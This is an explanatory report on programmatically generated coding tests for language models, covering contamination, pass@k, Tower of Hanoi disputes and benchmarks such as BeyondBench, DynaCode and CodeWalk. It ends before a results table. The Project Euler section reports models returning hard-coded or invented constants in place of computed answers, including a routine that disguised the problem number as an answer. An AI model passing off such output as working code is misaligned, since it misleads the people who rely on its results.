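# Programmatically generated coding tasks as a test of algorithmic reasoning in language models

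## What a generated coding test is and why fixed tests leave doubt

A generated coding test is a set of programming tasks that a computer program, called the generator, produces on demand, along with a way to check each answer. The generator usually has a difficulty parameter, a setting such as input size that the tester can raise to make the tasks harder. Researchers give these tests to large language models, which learn to write text and code by training on very large collections of both, and which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

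A model may write a correct program by working out a procedure that fits the problem, even if it has never seen the problem in that form. This report calls that algorithmic reasoning. The model may instead recall a solution stored from training, either word for word or in substance. Most of the scores that people quote for coding models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that anyone can download. Reasoning and recall are hard to tell apart on these sets, which is largely why task generators exist.

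### Writing programs and predicting what they do

In most coding tests, the model reads a description in English, often with an example or two, and returns a program. A grader then runs the program on hidden tests, which are inputs and expected outputs that the model has not seen, and one wrong output fails the whole attempt. Much of this procedure goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with about eight tests each. Chen and colleagues graded programs by running them because two correct programs can look nothing alike, so comparing a model's text with a reference solution, a program that the testers accept as correct, gives a lower score to a correct program that is written differently.

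Ask a model the same question twice and it will often write two different programs, so the score needs a rule about attempts. The usual one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is the single-attempt success rate. To estimate it, the tester draws n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c answers that pass, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

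where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible k-answer draws that contain only failures. With ten answers of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The average over all problems is the benchmark score. Anyone comparing two reports should check k first: the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval at one attempt, and over 70% when it had a hundred attempts and one success was enough.

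A test can also require the model to state what a given program outputs for a given input. The model works without tools, since it would otherwise run the code. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) contains 800 such tasks on Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 81% of the outputs right.

By October 2026, the test programs were larger. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) used 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. One is a short loop that reads a string of zeros and ones and updates three counts at each character. On the input 00110 it prints 9, which a reader can check by hand in a minute. On a string of 1,002 alternating digits it prints 251502, which is tedious to check by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, predicted 93.0% of the shorter runs correctly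 at high reasoning effort and 46.2% at minimal effort.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark with both kinds of task, that models good at writing programs also tend to be good at predicting their output. Still, these are different skills. Chen, Bucur and colleagues note that when Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of Python programs running, the model's CRUXEval output score rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix, barely changed (18.6% without the records, 18.4% with them).

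### How a fixed test ages

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. In 2021, Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid it. Their model, Codex, had trained on a large part of the code-sharing site GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Writing problems by hand protects them only until they are published.

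For LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues collected new problems from three contest sites, recorded their release dates, and scored each model only on problems released after its training data ended. The dates also cast doubt on older scores. GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems released after its stated cutoff in November 2023, and a DeepSeek model's scores dropped sharply on those released after August 2023. The newer problems may simply have been harder, although the same models' scores were much steadier from month to month on AtCoder, another of the three sites, according to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, a wiki article on the benchmark.

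Dating problems works only while someone keeps adding new ones. In July 2026 the latest public release, with 1,055 problems, still ended in April 2025, so a model whose training data run past that month may have seen any of them. The top scores are also close together. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard that the evaluation company has archived as saturated, Claude Fable 5.1 led on September 1, 2026 with 90.52%, and the top twenty models were within four points of one another. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.44% on the same leaderboard. *BenchEvolver* (2026) reports that frontier models pass the easy problems more than 99% of the time. Some of the remaining failures may be due to faulty tests, since the maintainers keep a public list of problems that have them.

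A model that scores 90% on a fixed test may have solved those problems without having memorized them, but nobody can tell from the score alone, and results from elsewhere give reason for suspicion. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because every frontier model it checked could reproduce the reference fix or details of the problem verbatim for some tasks, according to the systematic review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Models also seem to have a larger advantage on older problems. *AlgoBench* (2026) tested models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 on known problems and on altered versions of them, and found a gap of 38.2 points for problems from 2020 and 23.1 points for problems from 2024.

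### Constants from memory on Project Euler

Recall is usually invisible because a program the model remembers runs just like one it works out. Some of it becomes visible with Project Euler, a site that has published about a thousand problems combining mathematics and programming, each with a single number as its answer. People have discussed the early problems online for about two decades, but the later ones much less.

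In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) gave 992 of these problems to three inexpensive models (Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) and asked for Java code that computes each answer. They told the models not to paste in known answers and not to test or revise the code. They then sorted the 7,593 resulting pieces of code by what each one does and found that 38.4% do not compute the value they return.

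In 1,843 cases the code returns a constant that can be checked against a published answer, and only 92 of those constants are right. The correct ones are concentrated among the early, well-known problems. Of the constants returned for problems 1 to 100, 44.3% match the published answer, compared with 0.1% from problem 401 on. In both ranges the models wrote down a number with no working, and for the obscure problems that number was almost always made up. Under one of the two prompts, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a routine that scrambles the problem's index number into something that looks like an answer, and used it 792 times without once being right.

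Adikari and Herath attribute the matching constants to recall, which is probably correct for most of them. But early Project Euler problems are also easier, and a model might occasionally have worked out a small answer before writing any code.

The collapse after problem 400 is weak evidence of what stronger models can do. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed attempts on problems 943 to 992, which the site published between May 2025 and April 2026. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could run code as they worked, succeeded in 88 to 89% of attempts.

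### Synthesising, retrieving and reciting

Copying a constant is the crudest form of recall, but with whole programs, recall is harder to distinguish from reasoning. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) ask what a model is doing when it writes Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for finding shortest routes through a network. It could be synthesising, which means reasoning from the problem statement to logic it has not seen in that exact form. It could be retrieving, which means rebuilding a correct implementation from what it knows of the algorithm's structure, possibly in code that nobody has written before. Or it could be reciting, which means reproducing part of one training example almost verbatim. Both retrieving and reciting count as recall here.

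Passing hidden tests doesn't show whether a model used synthesis, retrieval or recitation, because the tests compare outputs and all three can produce the same program. However, they fail under different conditions. Synthesis may fail when a problem is too new. Retrieval gets worse as the programming language or input format becomes less common in the training data, and recitation fails as soon as the stored text no longer fits the request.

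A tester can look for changes to a task that make a model fail. Maveli and colleagues built AlgoREval, a set of 599 tasks on 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages, and tested 15 mostly small models on it in October 2026. For the same model and algorithm, pass rates dropped by more than ten points when the task gave the network as a matrix instead of a list of links. A programmer who understands the algorithm would need a few extra lines of code to handle the matrix, so the drop looks like a failure to retrieve the right solution from memory.

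The paper also compares the models' solutions with one another, finds no identical solutions in 2,625 pairs, and treats this as evidence against recitation. That inference is weaker than it sounds, since two models reciting from different web pages would also produce different code. The paper acknowledges that observable behaviour alone cannot fully separate retrieval from synthesis.

### A toy generator

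A pass on a known problem is weak evidence of algorithmic reasoning, so the obvious next step is to use unpublished problems. A small generator can illustrate how much this helps. Suppose it has ten operations on a list of whole numbers: reverse it, sort it, drop the first item, move the first item to the end, double every item, square every item, add 3 to every item, keep only the even items, remove duplicates, and replace the items with running totals. The generator picks d operations at random, with repeats allowed, and chains them. For d = 5, a task might be to write a function that keeps the even items, replaces them with running totals, reverses the list, adds 3 to every item, and drops the first one.

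No human has to solve this task, because the generator has a tested line of code for each operation. It joins five of these lines into a reference solution and runs that on random lists to produce the hidden tests. On the list [4, 7, 2, 6, 1], the steps give, in turn, [4, 2, 6], [4, 6, 12], [12, 6, 4], [15, 9, 7] and [9, 7]. Reversing the list before taking the totals would make the final result [11, 15], so a model has to apply the steps in the right order. The same generator can also make prediction tasks, in which the model gets the combined program and a list and has to give the output.

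With ten choices at each step there are 10⁵ = 100,000 ordered chains at depth 5 and 10⁸ = 100 million at depth 8. Suppose that a million random chains had somehow found their way into a model's training data. At depth 5 they would cover practically every task the generator can produce. At depth 8 they would cover about 1%, so a new draw is almost certainly one the model has never seen, and the tester does not have to trust anybody's stated training cutoff. (The count flatters the generator somewhat. Reversing twice does nothing, and doubling then reversing is the same as reversing then doubling, so the 100 million descriptions amount to fewer distinct programs.)

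This guarantees only that the chain is new. Each operation is a line or two of Python that appears many times in any coding model's training data, and the task lists the operations in order. A model can pass by retrieving eight familiar snippets and writing them in that order. It doesn't have to find a procedure, because the description already provides one. The toy task is therefore a fair test of careful assembly but a poor one of algorithmic reasoning.

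Even a good model once struggled to combine simple operations. In 2021, Chen, Tworek and colleagues built a generator much like this one, using 13 operations on strings, such as converting to lowercase or removing every third character. The pass rate of their 12-billion-parameter Codex fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation. They observed that a human programmer who can chain two of these operations should be able to chain any number. Models have improved greatly since, and later tests join whole problems instead of one-line operations.

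### What a steady score and a falling score support

Generated tests work by making tasks progressively less like anything the model could have memorized. The tester can use longer chains of steps, larger inputs, altered versions of known problems or unfamiliar programming languages. If the model's score holds steady as the tasks change, recall explains less of it, because the model could have memorized less of what the tasks require. Recall always plays some role, since the model can remember parts of a solution it has never seen in full.

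A drop in score is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. Longer tasks alone can lower the score. A model that gets each step of the toy task right 95% of the time, independently, completes 77% of five-step chains and 66% of eight-step chains, even though it is equally reliable at every step. The model may also run out of space for its answer, misread an ambiguous sentence or be graded by a faulty test. Or it may have been relying on memorized solutions before the drop.

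Chen, Bucur and colleagues found a drop in accuracy that memory of the program does not explain. They asked models to predict a shorter and a longer run of the same source code. Whatever a model remembered of the program was equally available both times, yet the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort fell from 93.0% to 77.0%. Across 2,397 matched Python comparisons, covering seven model settings, models were right on the shorter input and wrong on the longer one in 528 cases, and the reverse in 147. The longer input can also send the program down different branches and produce bigger numbers and longer answers, so the researchers do not attribute the drop to length alone. Finding the cause requires tests that change as few of these factors as possible at a time.

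## Templates in which one size is raised

The simplest generators keep one problem and change only its size. The tester writes a template, which is a problem statement with a gap for the input, such as "Here is a list of whole numbers: [list]. What is the largest difference between two neighbours?" The generator fills the gap with n random numbers, say between −1,000 and 1,000, where n is the difficulty parameter. A solver, which is an ordinary program for that one problem, then computes the answer. For the list [12, −5, 40, 33], the differences are 17, 45 and 7, so the answer is 45.

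A task family is all the tasks that one template can produce. This family has more than 10²⁶ eight-number lists alone, so it is even harder to memorize than the toy generator's chains. But a model doesn't need to memorize it, because the same obvious method works for every list.

Raising n therefore makes the task harder if the model must give the answer, but not if it must write a program. To give the answer for a list of 64 numbers, the model has to do 63 subtractions while keeping track of the largest result so far, and a single error can make the answer wrong. If it writes a program instead, the same line of Python works for four numbers or four million.

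Size can still matter for programs, mostly through time limits. Suppose the task is to check whether any two numbers in a list add up to zero. A program that checks every pair makes about 500,000 checks for a list of 1,000 numbers. For a million numbers it makes about 500 billion, which takes well over an hour at 100 million checks a second. A program that puts each number into a lookup table as it goes needs only about a million steps. Both can finish within the time limit at n = 1,000, but only the second can at a million. Larger instances can also contain cases that small ones lack, which the program must then handle. If neither happens, a tester who raises n learns nothing new about a model that writes programs.

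### Working out what generated code does

The early experiments on how well models execute procedures used generated code. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six models could work out the results of short Python programs without running them. All six models are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest, but later tests reuse the templates.

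The simplest template was the straight-line program, which has no loops or branches. Each program gives starting values to five variables, then adds, subtracts or copies them in 10 to 50 instructions, and the model must state the final value of one variable. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did this reliably. Llama 2 70B, released a year before Llama 3, could not follow even short programs.

Nested loops were harder. If each loop repeats ten times, one loop takes ten steps and three nested loops take a thousand, although the program is only a couple of lines longer. La Malfa and colleagues kept the results between −1,024 and 1,024 so that large numbers would not cause mistakes. The best models' accuracy still dropped most sharply with more than two levels of nesting.

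The models reached some correct answers without following the code. On deeply nested loops, GPT-4 often guessed the result from the pattern. GPT-3.5 was accurate on sorting programs with 40 numbers, the longest lists in the test, because it had stopped tracing the steps and just wrote the numbers in order. La Malfa and colleagues call this lazy execution. The shortcut is sensible, but a tester who wants to measure execution should avoid programs whose output is obvious from their purpose.

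The group's 2025 follow-up, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, paired each program with an equivalent story, for example about people exchanging goods. Except on sorting, scores on the code and the stories were mostly correlated, which suggests that generated code can often replace word problems that take much longer to write. GPT-4o did well on short programs in which only five instructions affected the answer, but its accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added irrelevant ones.

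Models can now follow much longer runs, but still not reliably. In the October 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort gave the correct final output of longer runs 77.0% of the time, but the correct values of variables partway through a loop in the same runs only 65.5% of the time. Across all the tasks it scored 74.8% at high effort and 25.2% at minimal effort, so most of its ability to execute code depends on writing out the working. On questions about one library routine for a network-flow problem, the best of seven model settings got 6 of 120 right, and the other six got none.

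### Tower of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public dispute in 2025 about reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer, centred on the difference between executing an algorithm and writing one. In June, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested several of these models on four puzzles that a generator can make larger, the best known of which is the Tower of Hanoi.

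The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack onto another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, and fifteen take 32,767. The program that prints the moves is about five lines long in both cases.

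Shojaee and colleagues at Apple required the complete list of moves, allowed no tools, and checked each move with a simulator. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others, 25 times at each size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle, and on the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the algorithm. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

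Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. His clearest point was that the Apple team had included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and scored every attempt at them as a failure. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

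Shojaee and colleagues later removed the impossible sizes. They pointed out that their models mostly failed from three pairs on, where the solution takes 11 moves, so the collapse did not depend on the impossible puzzles. This is a fair defence of their data, but the failure did not extend to other models of the time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave only solvable versions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had little trouble with three pairs. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor way to set this puzzle's difficulty, because the size of the boat matters more.

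Lawsen's other objection was that the longer solutions exceeded the output limit. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he estimated ten tokens per Hanoi move. A solution for 15 disks would then need about 328,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed, so no model could have passed. The largest puzzle that fits has 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this objection too and dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

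However, the output limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, since 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, quoting model output about stopping "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some unfinished lists, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40. With ten disks, it came within the first hundred of 1,023 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time, each time from the current position, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. They ran only ten trials per size, but together with the early mistakes, their result is good evidence that something besides output length contributed to the failures.

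Lawsen then asked instead for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They are right, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

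But the same fact weakens their conclusion. A model that can write the correct program already has the algorithm, so its failure at eight disks is a failure to carry out 255 moves without a mistake. The Apple experiments showed that leading models in mid-2025 were unreliable at this, even when given the procedure and ample room to write. Lawsen showed that some of the puzzles were impossible and that the models could produce the Hanoi program. Neither set of results shows whether a model can derive an algorithm it has not met before.

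### How small errors make a collapse

Small independent errors can produce a sudden collapse. They add up as they do in the toy generator's chains, but faster, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A solver that gets 99.7% of moves right completes 83% of six-disk puzzles, 46% of eight-disk puzzles and 5% of ten-disk puzzles.

In real models, however, the error rate per move seems to depend on the size of the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle, but on eight disks it typically made mistakes around move 40. Random sampling isn't the main cause of the mistakes. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely next token, it failed at eight disks, whereas with the usual random sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles.

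A theory of how such errors build up comes from Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. At each step, a language model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, and on a long repetitive task it does this slightly wrongly many times over. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the small errors add up and that the output is wrong once the total passes a threshold. The accuracy a on a task of length c is then

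a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete form. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, that gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. The curve stays almost flat and then drops quickly, without any separate point at which reasoning breaks down.

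Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most of the results well, and better than a constant independent error rate did, but it failed completely on one task. The results show that a sharp fall in accuracy on a long task is what accumulating errors would produce. However, r and q are fitted separately for each model and prompt, so a good fit does not prove that the proposed mechanism is correct.

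Better test design can help locate the errors. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and requires it to write the new position after every move. A grader can then tell a badly chosen move from a correct move that the model recorded wrongly.

### BeyondBench

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) has a larger set of templates that avoids the two faults in the Apple tests, with 44 tasks in three suites. The easy suite has 29 tasks on lists of numbers, including the one about the largest difference between neighbours. The medium suite has five tasks on continuing number sequences, in 49 variations. The hard suite has ten puzzle tasks, in 68 variations. Together, these two suites have 117 variations. The hard tasks include the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku, colouring a network so that linked points have different colours, and N-Queens, which means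 placing n queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

For simple tasks, the generator computes the answer directly. For most of the puzzles, it uses a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that searches for every arrangement satisfying a set of rules. If the solver finds no solution, the generator discards the puzzle. If it finds several, the grader accepts any of them. For example, N-Queens has 92 solutions on an 8 × 8 board, and a grader with one stored answer would reject the other 91. The generator also shrinks any puzzle whose solution would not fit in the model's output.

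Srivastava and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ possible problems per task and treat this as protection against contamination. Many of these problems differ only trivially. Naming three Hanoi pegs with different letters, for instance, gives 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 versions of one puzzle with the same solution. As with the toy generator, the protection also covers only exact copies of a problem. The researchers acknowledge this and regard learning a general method from similar problems as legitimate.

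The tests covered 101 models, the newest from 2025. Three OpenAI models were tested both without tools and with a calculator, code execution and web search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Easy, no tools | Medium, no tools | Hard, no tools | Easy, with tools | Medium, with tools | Hard, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 61.6 | 50.3 | 97.3 | 81.7 | 71.7 |
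| GPT-5-mini | 91.7 | 64.4 | 41.4 | 96.1 | 79.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.3 | 33.6 | 22.3 | 96.1 | 80.1 | 69.8 |

Without tools, GPT-5-nano is far behind the larger models, but with tools it almost catches up. Code execution accounts for much of the gain and web search for almost none. A small model can often write a standard solver for a puzzle that it could not work through step by step, and the computer then carries out the steps without error.

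The tools also distort the benchmark's main ranking, where the GPT-5 models are allowed to use them. GPT-5 leads the hard suite in that ranking with 71.7%, ahead of the open model GPT-OSS-120B with 59.4%. Without tools, GPT-5 scores 50.3%, below GPT-OSS-120B's score.

The medium scores also need some caution. Nearly every model, from the smallest Qwen to GPT-5, followed the required answer format in exactly 92.00% of cases. Such different models are unlikely to all make formatting mistakes at the same rate, so a fixed share of the items probably has a fault that no model can avoid.

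On several tasks accuracy falls steeply with size, as it did in the Apple tests. Models solved 80 to 90% of 4 × 4 Sudokus but fewer than 10% of 9 × 9 ones, and most open models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks failed with six. But in puzzles where letters stand for the digits of a sum, accuracy often rose with the length of the words, in one case from 78.0% to 90.4%. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the extra structure helps. This makes sense, because each additional column rules out some possibilities. Testers therefore have to check that a larger setting makes a task harder.

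The researchers also repeated Apple's experiment of putting the algorithm in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 18.4% to 24.2% on seven-disk Hanoi, from 8.2% to 12.1% on 9 × 9 Sudoku and from 22.3% to 28.7% on N-Queens with eight queens. They conclude that the difficulty is in executing the algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi results support this conclusion. Seven disks take 127 moves, so a success rate of 18.4% corresponds to getting 98.7% of moves right if the errors are independent, and a model that didn't know the procedure would do much worse. The inference is less certain for Sudoku, because the solver has to try possibilities and back out of dead ends, and a description of the method leaves most of that work to be done.

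*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a more direct experiment. Two reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, first solved a step of a long problem by writing and running a program. The researchers then left the successful program and its output in view but told the models that they could no longer run code. Accuracy was 0.4% or lower, and repeated revision did not improve it. When the larger model could run code, a single run was often enough, even at a depth setting about four times as high.

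### BouncingSim

If the model has to write the program, the generator must raise a size that changes what the program needs to do. BouncingSim is a template of this kind. It comes from DELTA, a set of coding tasks that *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced to study reinforcement learning. DELTA also includes Manufactoria, a puzzle in an invented programming language.

The task grew out of an informal test for comparing chatbots, in which a model writes an animation of a ball bouncing inside a polygon and viewers judge whether it looks right. Sun and colleagues replaced the viewers' judgment with a numerical answer that a grader can check. Each prompt gives the shape of the container and the objects' starting positions and velocities, and the model must write a program that returns an object's position at a given later time. The expected answer comes from a simulation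 of the same scene in Box2D, a widely used physics engine.

The generator can vary the number of corners of the polygons, the speed of the objects, the motion of the container, the strength of gravity, and the number of objects and containers. Sun and colleagues sort the tasks into six families, including rotating containers, gravity, and multiple objects, and combine the settings into five difficulty tiers: Basic, Easy, Medium, Hard and Extreme. Each family has 50 test problems per tier, and each model attempted each problem four times.

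Some of these settings require the program to handle more cases. A single ball can hit only the walls. With two balls, the program also has to detect when they touch and calculate how each rebounds, and with five balls it has to check ten pairs. A rotating wall is moving when the ball hits it, so the formula for a fixed wall gives the wrong rebound. A model can't handle these changes by increasing a number in a memorized program.

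GPT-5 did best of the four models tested, but it solved only about 30% of the tasks with several containers even in the Basic tier. On tasks with several objects, its success rate fell from about 80% in the Basic tier to about 10% in the Medium tier. The other models usually solved at most 30 to 40% of tasks in the easier tiers and close to none in the Hard and Extreme tiers.

That drop is more relevant to algorithmic reasoning than a drop on the Tower of Hanoi, because the computer carries out all the steps and the model only writes the program. Recall may still help in the Basic tier, since programs for a ball in a polygon have been popular online. Numerical error could also explain part of the drop. Collisions between balls magnify tiny differences in position, and Box2D itself is inexact because it advances in small time steps. A program with correct physics could drift away from the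 expected answer after enough collisions, so the results depend on how much error the grader allows.

Nobody seems to have published BouncingSim scores for models newer than GPT-5, so the 10% result dates from 2025 and may be well below what models of late 2026 can do.

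## Joining solved problems into larger ones

BouncingSim's designers made its tasks harder by thinking of new physics to add. A generator can also make harder tasks by joining problems that people have already written and solved. It needs a stock of small problems with verified solutions, a rule for which ones fit together, an operator that merges the chosen problems into a single task, and a check on the result. The composition depth N, the number of small problems in each task, sets the difficulty.

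The toy generator of list operations has the same design, but its parts are single lines of code. When the parts are whole problems, a tester can measure how often a model solves each one separately and then calculate how often it should solve them when they are joined.

### DynaCode

*DynaCode* (2025) joins short Python functions. Its stock is about 400 problems, mostly from MBPP+, a set of beginner-level exercises, plus 40 newer ones from LeetCode. The generator sorts them into four units by cyclomatic complexity, a measure from 1976 of how many independent routes lead through a program. To compute it, a tool draws the reference solution as a graph, in which each node is a block of code without branches and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. With E edges, V nodes and P separate pieces (one, for a single function), the complexity is

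ν = E − V + 2P.

A function with one if-else has four blocks: the test, the two branches and the code after them. Four edges connect these, so ν = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. For most functions, counting the decisions and adding one is quicker. Adding up a list with Python's built-in sum involves no decisions, so its complexity is 1 and it belongs to Unit 1. Adding the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers takes a loop, which counts as one decision, so it belongs to Unit 2.

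The generator then picks one of 16 call graphs, which lay out how up to five functions pass their results to one another. It fills the graph with functions from one unit whose input and output types match, runs the combined program, and discards it if it crashes. This yields 189 million different tasks. One task is to list the first n Fibonacci numbers, square them, sum the squares, take the square root and check whether the result is a whole number. For n = 5, the steps give [0, 1, 1, 2, 3], [0, 1, 1, 4, 9], 15, about 3.87, and False. The prompt describes each function and where its output goes, so the model is given the plan, as it is in the toy generator.

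The table gives pass@1 in percent for four of the twelve models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | MBPP+ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 74.4 | 48.7 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 41.6 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 54.9 | 31.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.7 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 25.6 | 26.1 |

Joining the problems reveals differences between models that score similarly on single ones. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are less than three points apart on MBPP+, but average 55.4% and 29.3% on the joined tasks.

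Cyclomatic complexity works less well as a difficulty scale. Seven of the twelve models do better on Unit 3 than on Unit 2, and Llama 3.3 70B does far better on Unit 3 than on any other unit. Counting decisions misses much of what makes a function hard to write, since a single loop that needs a clever idea can be harder than six plain conditions. When Chen and colleagues tested models on predicting program output in October 2026, they also found no consistent tendency for models to make more mistakes on programs with higher cyclomatic complexity.

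The shape of the call graph seems to matter more. Averaged over the four units, the models did clearly better on chains than on graphs with several branches. The number of functions does not fully explain this, because the five-function chain is among the easier graphs even though no graph has more functions.

*DynaCode* also includes an experiment on memorization. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on MBPP+ raised its score on that benchmark from 69.7% to 88.6%, whereas training it on joined tasks raised its score on them only from 32.6% to 36.0%. The comparison is uneven because the model saw each MBPP+ problem five times and each joined task once. A more informative test, training on the single functions alone, cut the score on joined tasks to 15.2%, so seeing a solution to every part did not help the model assemble them. It may even have taught the model to answer with one function when the task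 required several.

### CodeWalk's problem graph

In *CODEWALK*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) turned composition into a general method and applied it to four kinds of coding task. Each building block, or atom, consists of a small problem, a reference solution and a program that checks answers. The atoms form a graph, with a link between any two that can be combined.

To build a task of depth N, the generator picks an atom at random. It then repeatedly adds a random unused atom that has a link to one already in the group, until the group has N atoms. If no such atom is left before then, it starts over. An operator merges the group into one program.

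Each merged task must pass two checks. First, every part must still be unsolved in the merged program, because merging can leave out a bug or make a part trivial, which would make the real depth less than N. Second, the merged reference solution must pass the same check that will later grade the models, which guarantees that the task is solvable. Ordinary programs write and check the tasks without using a language model. The generator produced more than 1,700 tasks, and the slowest of the four domains took about four hours of computing.

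### Four kinds of joined task

In bug repair, an atom is a bug that developers fixed in a public code repository, together with the fix and the tests that fail without it. The generator links two bugs if their fixes change the same file. It restores the code from before the earliest fix and adds the tests for all the chosen bugs. One pair comes from python-tabulate, a library that prints tables. The first bug shifts the column headers when the user hides a named index, and the second prints spurious headers above an empty table. The generator accepts the pair because both sets of tests fail on the old code and pass once both fixes are applied.

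The generator accepted 74% of single bugs, 25% of pairs and 11% of triples. It found only 15 groups of four in 270 repositories, so the test stops at groups of three (N = 3). The models work as agents that can run commands and edit files over many steps. They get the list of failing tests and have to make all of them pass.

Proof completion uses Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. Verus needs a statement of what each function guarantees and, for each loop, a fact that stays true on every pass. The generator chains functions so that each takes the previous one's output, then removes these annotations, and the model has to write new ones that let Verus prove the whole chain. In one task, the first function collects the last letter of each string and the second checks whether any of them is z. For the strings "az" and "by", the first returns [z, y] and the second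 returns true.

In complexity analysis, the model reads a chain of Python functions and picks one of seven labels for how the running time grows with the size of the input. It has to keep track of how much data each function passes to the next, because a function that is fast on n items can be slow if the function before it produces n² of them. The generator discards any chain whose answer is the label of its slowest function, since a model could get that right without considering how the functions fit together.

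In clone equivalence tasks, a model must decide whether two Java programs always give the same result. Each atom is a pair of methods that human reviewers judged equivalent or not, with tests to confirm their judgment. The generator chains the first methods of N pairs into one program and the second methods into another. In half of the tasks all the pairs are equivalent, and in the other half exactly one is not.

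Fang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi-K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

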